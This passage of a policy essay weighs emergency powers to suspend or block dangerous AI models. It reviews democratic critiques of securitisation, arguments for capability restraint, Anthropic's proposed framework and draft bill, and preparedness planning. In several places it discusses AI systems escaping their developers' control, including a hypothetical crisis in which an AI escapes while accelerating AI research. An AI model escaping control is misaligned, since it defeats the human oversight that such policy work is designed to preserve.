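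Claudia Aradau, a scholar of international politics, criticised emergency procedure on democratic grounds in a 2004 article. Emergency procedure is fast because it leaves out the debates, hearings and court cases through which people can object. Democracy depends on those slow steps, so a government that skips them damages the democracy it is trying to protect. Aradau also warned that security talk divides people into those who need protection and those who are dangerous.

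Secrecy makes the loss of debate worse. Officials often say that they cannot publish their evidence without helping an enemy, which leaves outsiders no way to judge whether their reasons are good. Power also moves to whoever has the authority to declare the emergency, and emergencies tend to last. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, during the hostage crisis, and his successors renewed it every year for more than four decades.

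These objections are serious, but ordinary politics is less open than they imply. If no official can stop the release of a dangerous model, a few people at a company decide in private whether to release it. The democratic argument against emergency power is therefore at least as strong an argument for public control over AI.

In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) raise a different worry in response to a 2020 essay by Nathan Sears. Sears proposed "existential security", a policy framework for the survival of humanity, to complement those built around the state or the individual. Hobson and Corry argue that speaking for humanity is itself a claim to power, because somebody has to decide what humanity needs and who may use force to provide it. In the past, powerful states have excluded people they called savages from "humanity" and justified wars in its name. Hobson and Corry fear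 that a "hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity" could do something similar.

They also object to treating risks as if they were threats, because a government that takes emergency measures against distant and uncertain risks may never run out of reasons for them. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which suggests that some future invention might make it easy to destroy civilisation, and that preventing this could require surveillance of everyone and policing that stops people before they act.

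The criticism is much stronger against plans on that scale than against an official who withdraws one product for two days. Hobson and Corry raise their concerns mostly as questions and do not say how else governments should deal with a danger that really would affect everyone. Still, their point about who speaks for humanity is relevant to AI, because many people who warn of extinction work for the companies building the technology.

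### The case for acting quickly

Ordinary politics may take too long. The EU, for example, spent more than three years on its AI Act. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei accepts that governments often have good reasons to be slow, since they hold grave powers. But he argues that AI could go from a toy to something like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the time Congress takes to pass a law.

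Legislating early is difficult. Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can rarely foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He says Anthropic supported only transparency laws in 2025 because stricter rules might have missed the real dangers. A general emergency power partly avoids the dilemma because legislators don't have to predict exactly what will go wrong.

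The other argument is that some harms cannot be undone. A company can restore a service that officials suspended by mistake, but nobody can recall a released virus or a set of published weights. If a mistaken restriction can be reversed but the harm it was meant to prevent cannot, it makes sense to act on less evidence than usual. But taken alone, this reasoning would justify almost any measure against a bad enough danger. It also assumes that the measure is reversible, which is true of a two-day suspension but not always of a new surveillance system or a powerful new agency.

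*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) gives the most careful version of this case. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes between learning to build AI safely, measuring how dangerous it is, and "capability restraint", the ability to slow or stop development when safety requires it. Safety research takes time, and if developers need more time than competition allows, they will build something they cannot control. Carlsmith writes that admitting this could happen and still rejecting restraint amounts to "our plan is to die", though opponents of restraint can deny that it could happen.

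He is most confident about "building the brakes", meaning creating the option to stop in case stronger evidence of danger appears. A society can do this without deciding to stop now. Advanced AI depends on large numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments some leverage.

Carlsmith sees serious practical problems with a halt, however. Governments can track chips much more easily than ideas. If research halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a hidden data centre with an eighth of the permitted computing power could reach the level of ability that the limit allows within three years. A halt would therefore become harder to maintain the longer it lasted. Agreeing to restart is also harder than agreeing to stop, because several countries might have to share the secrets of how a new model works before they could jointly approve it as safe.

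Carlsmith thinks restraint could also do harm. Like Aradau and Hobson, he worries about concentrated power, because an international body that decides who may build advanced AI would be extremely powerful. Democracies might fall behind authoritarian states, and clumsy rules might cause a backlash without making anyone safer. He also mentions "overhangs", in which progress builds up during a pause and then reaches an unprepared society all at once. He is more optimistic about regulation within one country than about international agreements, but not very optimistic about either.

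The critics and Carlsmith disagree less than they first appear to, because he fears many of the same abuses and most of the critics' complaints concern powers that officials improvise, keep secret or never give up. A legislature can deal with some of these problems by deciding before an emergency what officials may do during one.

### Emergency powers written in advance

Several proposals from 2024 to 2026 would prepare governments for an AI emergency. Amodei suggested making testing mandatory and letting the government block a model's release, and Anthropic (2026) set out the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Chatham House, a British think tank, has recommended standing contingency powers as part of a wider plan for AI crises.

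| | Anthropic's June framework | Anthropic's October draft bill | Chatham House proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A missing or inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | A foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people | Conditions that the government defines in advance |
| Who decides | An agency, or a court at the agency's request | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | The national government |
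| Evidence | Company reports and independent evaluations | The department's own case, which the court assesses without deference | Left open |
| Review | Fast-track challenge in court | The court decides before any order takes effect | Judicial limits, scrutiny and transparency |
| Expiry | Emergency orders lapse unless a court upholds them; a ban on new releases ends when the company corrects the violation | None in the reported provisions | Restrictions are temporary, with no set length |

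### Anthropic's June framework

The June framework covers companies that train models with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a report on these risks at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of it.

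A government agency could step in if a company had not completed its reports or evaluations, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or did not have enough time or access. It could also act if the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could seek fines or stop the company from releasing further models until it corrected the problem. In extreme cases it could restrict models already in use.

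Anthropic offers legislators a choice of safeguards against abuse. They could make the agency go to court for every penalty. In an imminent catastrophe, the agency's order could take effect before going to court, but would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The agency would have to treat equally capable models alike. Legislators could also forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk.

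That last safeguard would make it harder for an official to invent a danger to punish a company. But it would also leave the official in the 48-hour case powerless, because the warning came from an outside tester rather than the company or its evaluator. The six-monthly cycle is another weakness. Amodei compares AI models to aircraft, which need approval before they carry passengers, but under the framework the public could use a new model for months before an evaluator reviewed the company's report on it.

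David Sacks objected that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) replied that plenty of industries do well under safety regulation. When the essay appeared, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would also accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to protect its dominance. The thresholds weaken that accusation because they would exempt small companies. A rival that grew large enough would face the same costs as Anthropic, but so would Google and OpenAI.

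A more practical worry is whether anyone has the capacity to evaluate the models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a different plan, in which the government's AI testing centre must evaluate each model before release but cannot block the release. If the centre misses its deadline, the company may release the model anyway. The institute points out that the centre's staff and equipment limit how effective such a rule can be. Anthropic's framework has a similar problem, since it relies on independent evaluators and Anthropic admits that a mature evaluation industry does not yet exist.

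Definitions could cause trouble too. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, but four years later there was still no settled definition of a "critical" incident, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. The proposals on AI already define incidents differently. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bipartisan House bill from Rep. Trahan's office, counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident. Anthropic's framework counts it only if somebody dies or is injured. The breach of Hugging Face in July injured nobody, so under the framework OpenAI might not have had to report it as a loss of control.

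### The court test in the October draft

The draft bill is narrower than the June framework. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) adds that a judge in Washington would decide whether to halt the model.

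Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, describes the test in more detail. The Commerce Department would have to make its own case, separate from anything an evaluator had found, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, complained that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The complaint is slightly overstated, since the court must find a grave and imminent risk before it can block anything. But once it has found such a risk, the court should weigh that risk against the harm of blocking the model.

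The evaluators would also be weaker than in the June framework, which suggested licensing them. Under the draft, they could certify themselves and take payment from the companies they check. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. They would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the department, a day more than the official in the example gets to deal with one.

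The draft would also bar other agencies and officials from suspending a model, according to Stanciuc. Hashim reports that it would stop state legislatures and courts from doing so because of catastrophic risk. The department could never set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, said that a law overriding state safety rules should at least create a federal system that can change over time. Hashim does credit the draft with good provisions on companies' security and on models that escape containment.

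Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the court test as protection against abuse but agreed that it must not be so strict that nobody can ever use the power. He said the damage thresholds came from Californian law and probably needed review, and he promised to rewrite the part that overrides state law. He also said the bill would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. If so, officials could avoid the court, as they did in June with what the Institute for Law & AI calls an unprecedented use of export controls.

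Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. He says this already happens, but in an improvised way that damaged relations with allies. He would prefer a formal power that companies could quickly challenge in court.

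Cimino had compared the court test to the rules for urgent dangers in workplaces. Mowshowitz points out that those rules are much faster than they sound, because a judge can issue an order without first notifying the employer. American law limits an order issued this way to five days. That seems a better model for AI than either the draft bill or an official acting alone. The official with 48 hours could take the tester's evidence to a judge on Monday afternoon, and the company could answer before the end of the week. A judge who heard only one side would sometimes make mistakes, but they would last days rather than months.

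### Preparing for an emergency

A legal power is of little use if nobody notices the danger or knows who should respond. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined how the US government would detect, and could respond to, three hypothetical crises: an AI system escapes control while speeding up AI research, a foreign government steals a model's weights, and users get around a public model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon.

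In the scenario about losing control, some of the company's employees see the danger coming but do not know whom to tell or whether anyone would take them seriously. Wasil and colleagues therefore recommend regular government interviews with staff, a hotline with trained operators, and inspectors based inside the companies, as in nuclear power stations. They also want an emergency response unit, plans with agreed triggers, regular drills and a clear division of work between agencies. With a tested plan, the official in the example would have known before Monday morning whom to call at the company, which experts could check the tester's claim that day and who had the authority to decide.

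Chatham House recommends drafting agreements before a crisis, because governments in a crisis usually reach for tools they already have. It cites HFCs, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. American officials had a full text for phasing them out years before countries adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. For AI, Chatham House proposes contingency powers to demand data and impose temporary restrictions. These powers would take effect automatically when certain conditions were met. It says the aim is to let governments act quickly without creating "a regime of exception that avoids democratic accountability".

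Automatic triggers leave less room for political favouritism, but somebody still has to decide whether the conditions have been met, and companies hold most of the information needed to judge that. Preparing for emergencies is meant to contain securitisation, but Hobson and Corry warn that making preparedness part of security policy could make securitisation deeper and wider than anyone originally wanted. An emergency unit needs emergencies to justify its budget, a problem Bigo would recognise from other security agencies.

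Legislators can limit exceptional powers over AI by giving one body the job of watching for danger and another the power to shut down a model. The monitoring body could gather evidence, run drills and take a case to a judge, but it could not order anything itself. Legislators could also require it to publish each request for an order, with its reasons, within a few months. A record of how often it warned of danger, and how often it was right, would help Congress decide whether to renew its powers.
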